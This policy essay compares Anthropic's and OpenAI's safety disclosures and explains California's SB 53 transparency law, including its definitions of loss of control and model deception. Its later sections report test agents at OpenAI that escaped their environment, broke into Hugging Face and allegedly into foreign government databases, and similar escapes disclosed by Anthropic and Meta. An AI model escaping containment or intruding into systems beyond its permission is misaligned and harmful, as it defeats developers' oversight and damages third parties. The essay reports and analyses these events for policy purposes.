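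The two accounts are compatible. A tester may be free to reach any conclusion, while OpenAI decides which conclusions appear in the system card, which is the document most readers will consult. In its survey answer, OpenAI pointed to METR, which published its own report and wrote that OpenAI's review had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone. This is good evidence about that report, but it cannot show whether OpenAI has left another tester's unwelcome finding out of a system card, and readers can't tell from the card itself.

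Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind claims the final say over what goes in its model cards. Anthropic said that its testers may publish after a company review that can remove material, and that it wrote its own summary of their main findings. It did not say who decides when it and the testers disagree.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in three of the four reviews, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and part of the evidence, from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues. The two reviews were therefore likely to reach similar conclusions about safety frameworks.

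The White House study ranked OpenAI first. It gave credit for public evidence of work across eight broad promises, while the framework study gave credit for detailed written commitments. OpenAI also came out slightly ahead in the Safety Index's risk assessment domain, despite the equal letter grades, because it tested for a wider range of dangers and used more outside testers. OpenAI seems to do best when reviewers look at how much safety work a company can show. Anthropic does better on the detail of its policies and on openness about how it instructs its models.

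The rankings also depend on which companies were rated. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places among the nine companies the institute graded. In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues ranked them fourth and seventh of 13. The institute did not grade the three companies ranked above Anthropic in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell models to businesses.

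## What disclosure laws have added

SB 53, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 29 September 2025, legally requires some of the disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI had made voluntarily. It deals only with catastrophic risk, a much narrower subject than either hub covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

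### Who has to publish what

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, was over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI are both far above that threshold.

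| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | By the day of release |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
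| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |

A company can put the information about a model in its system card. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

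The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

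A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic facts and report incidents.

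Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Summaries of risk from internal use are also confidential, so under two of the five duties in the table, companies report to the state but not to the public.

### What became binding

Much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do, as the think tank Brookings points out. The main changes for Anthropic and OpenAI are these:

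| Information | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Both companies published one | Required, and the company must follow it |
| Tests for catastrophic dangers | In system cards and Anthropic's model summaries | Summary required with each new frontier model |
| Role of outside testers | In system cards, if the company chose | Required |
| Scores for jailbreaks, hallucinations and over-refusal | In system cards and on OpenAI's hub | Not required |
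| Account bans, appeals and child-safety reports | On Anthropic's hub | Not required |

Some of the lapses of spring 2025 would now be illegal if the models were above the law's computing threshold. Google could not wait until weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 to publish its safety results. OpenAI could not skip a report on GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a "frontier" model, because the law defines that term by the amount of computing used. But outsiders usually cannot check that amount. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when recommending changes to the definitions.

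The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case. The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides what is substantial and explains how in its framework. Even if OpenAI had counted the update as substantial, it would not have had to test for sycophancy, which is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

SB 53 also does not stop a company from cutting information it does not list. In September 2026, Anthropic dropped four basic facts, including the knowledge cutoff, from its model summaries, and the law lists none of them. OpenAI could stop maintaining its table of scores without breaking this law.

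But the law does cover the companies' voluntary pages, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic does not have to summarise its biological weapons tests on its hub, but it could face a penalty if it misrepresents them there. A false figure for banned accounts would not break this rule.

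### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates it to 19 December and describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as model weight security and incident response. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

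The separation matters because SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework covers only the one a company publishes under the law. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it has probably not violated SB 53, unless it misleads the public about it. It can also change the voluntary policy without having to give reasons within 30 days. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, the first of which turned some binding commitments into recommendations for the industry.

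One reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company has a reason to set easy targets if it could be fined $1 million for missing one. A separate voluntary policy lets it set harder targets. The drawback is that readers have to know which promises the state can enforce.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which focus on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish their frameworks. The federal government has meanwhile opposed state regulation of the most advanced models.

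The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. SB 53 has no such rule, but a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet the Act's requirements.

### The argument for a legal minimum

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued mainly that as models become more powerful, companies have more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It said that if the law makes everyone disclose, no company gains by disclosing less. Anthropic added in a later post on compliance that the law keeps companies from abandoning these practices "quietly".

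OpenAI's hub lends this some support, since the company stopped listing it among its safety work without announcing a replacement. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill. It already published a framework and system cards, so the new duties would cost it less than they would cost a rival that did neither. But it criticised the bill for asking too little. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules.

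The legislature partly shared Anthropic's reasoning. It found that the major developers had made it an industry practice to publish frameworks, but that "not all developers" reported consistently or in enough detail. It drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which experts convened by Newsom recommended a "trust but verify" approach, meant to reduce serious risks while leaving room for innovation.

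The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also supports mandated transparency. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed technical rules can. A legislature that fixed a list of safety tests in 2025, for example, might have chosen some that models had saturated by 2026. A requirement that companies publish whatever tests they run stays useful longer, but it lets them choose the tests.

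### OpenAI's argument for federal and international rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 11 August, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for national security risks.

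Lehane's best argument was that federal and international bodies could do reviews "that a state simply cannot do". Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require classified information and national security specialists. SB 53 relies mostly on documents that the companies write themselves, so a company under a federal testing agreement might well face closer scrutiny than one that only publishes the required summaries. OpenAI (2025) also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer, and that small companies could not afford to comply.

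The proposal's weakness was that a company could have satisfied it just by signing a voluntary agreement. Companies can usually leave such agreements, and a test done for a federal agency does not by itself give the public any information.

Under the final version of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company that takes this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53. The exception does not cover the duty to publish frameworks and model reports, and it does not mention the EU code. The legislature addressed OpenAI's concern for small companies through the revenue threshold.

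### Publication without verification

Other critics think the law requires too little proof. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the kind of audit the law lost, in which outside experts would use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and assess its practices against a standard. The alternative is to let companies grade "their own homework", which has had mixed results in other industries. SB 53 requires a company to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the company could comply by reporting that none did. It may also redact trade secrets and security details, although it must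 describe and justify the redactions where it can, and keep the full text for five years.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) called the law "a critical first step" that produces evidence for later policy. They thought California still had to strengthen independent assessment and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. They know the subject well, and some now have a stake in it. One of them has since joined Anthropic, another works for the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

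Staff who speak up are another check on what a company publishes. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed SB 53's new protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53. This leaves a gap in protection for someone outside the safety teams, such as a salesperson or an engineer on another product, who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

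### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the incident triggered no duty under SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

The law's definitions help explain this. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The fourth, deception of the developer, is the closest fit, because the agents got around controls meant to contain them. But OpenAI could argue that the agents did not deceive it, or that the incident did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as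 a state senator, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point out that the public heard about the break-in even though no rule required disclosure. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to send the state a confidential report, and the public might have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymised total. Still, Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping it secret.

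Supporters of a legal minimum can reply that OpenAI chose how much to disclose. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The other cases may have been minor, but this is hard to judge because, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI refused to give details of all of them.

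The case also supports the argument for national rules. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases with sensitive health information. A single state is poorly placed to oversee incidents like that.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, which is the most telling detail for those who want verification. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when a company discovers an incident, so a stricter reporting rule would not have helped before then. An auditor who examined the test environment beforehand might have found the weakness.

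### What OpenAI asked for afterwards

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to widen the law it had opposed. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to Constantin, OpenAI defined the incidents to watch for narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not agents that broke only into OpenAI's own systems, although the cybersecurity rules might help prevent such break-ins.

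Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the changes could create a "moat" around established companies because newer ones would struggle to pay for the monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He accepted that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The objection is weaker while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

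The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supported four more state bills in September, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, while still calling on Congress to make rules for advanced AI mandatory.

### Enforcement

Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.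 SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaches of its own rules.

OpenAI's voluntary statements are part of the case against it. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure, and that it broke its own internal policies. SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable, but not every internal policy. If the court accepts the claim about misleading statements, companies will face legal risk for safety assurances that no disclosure law required.
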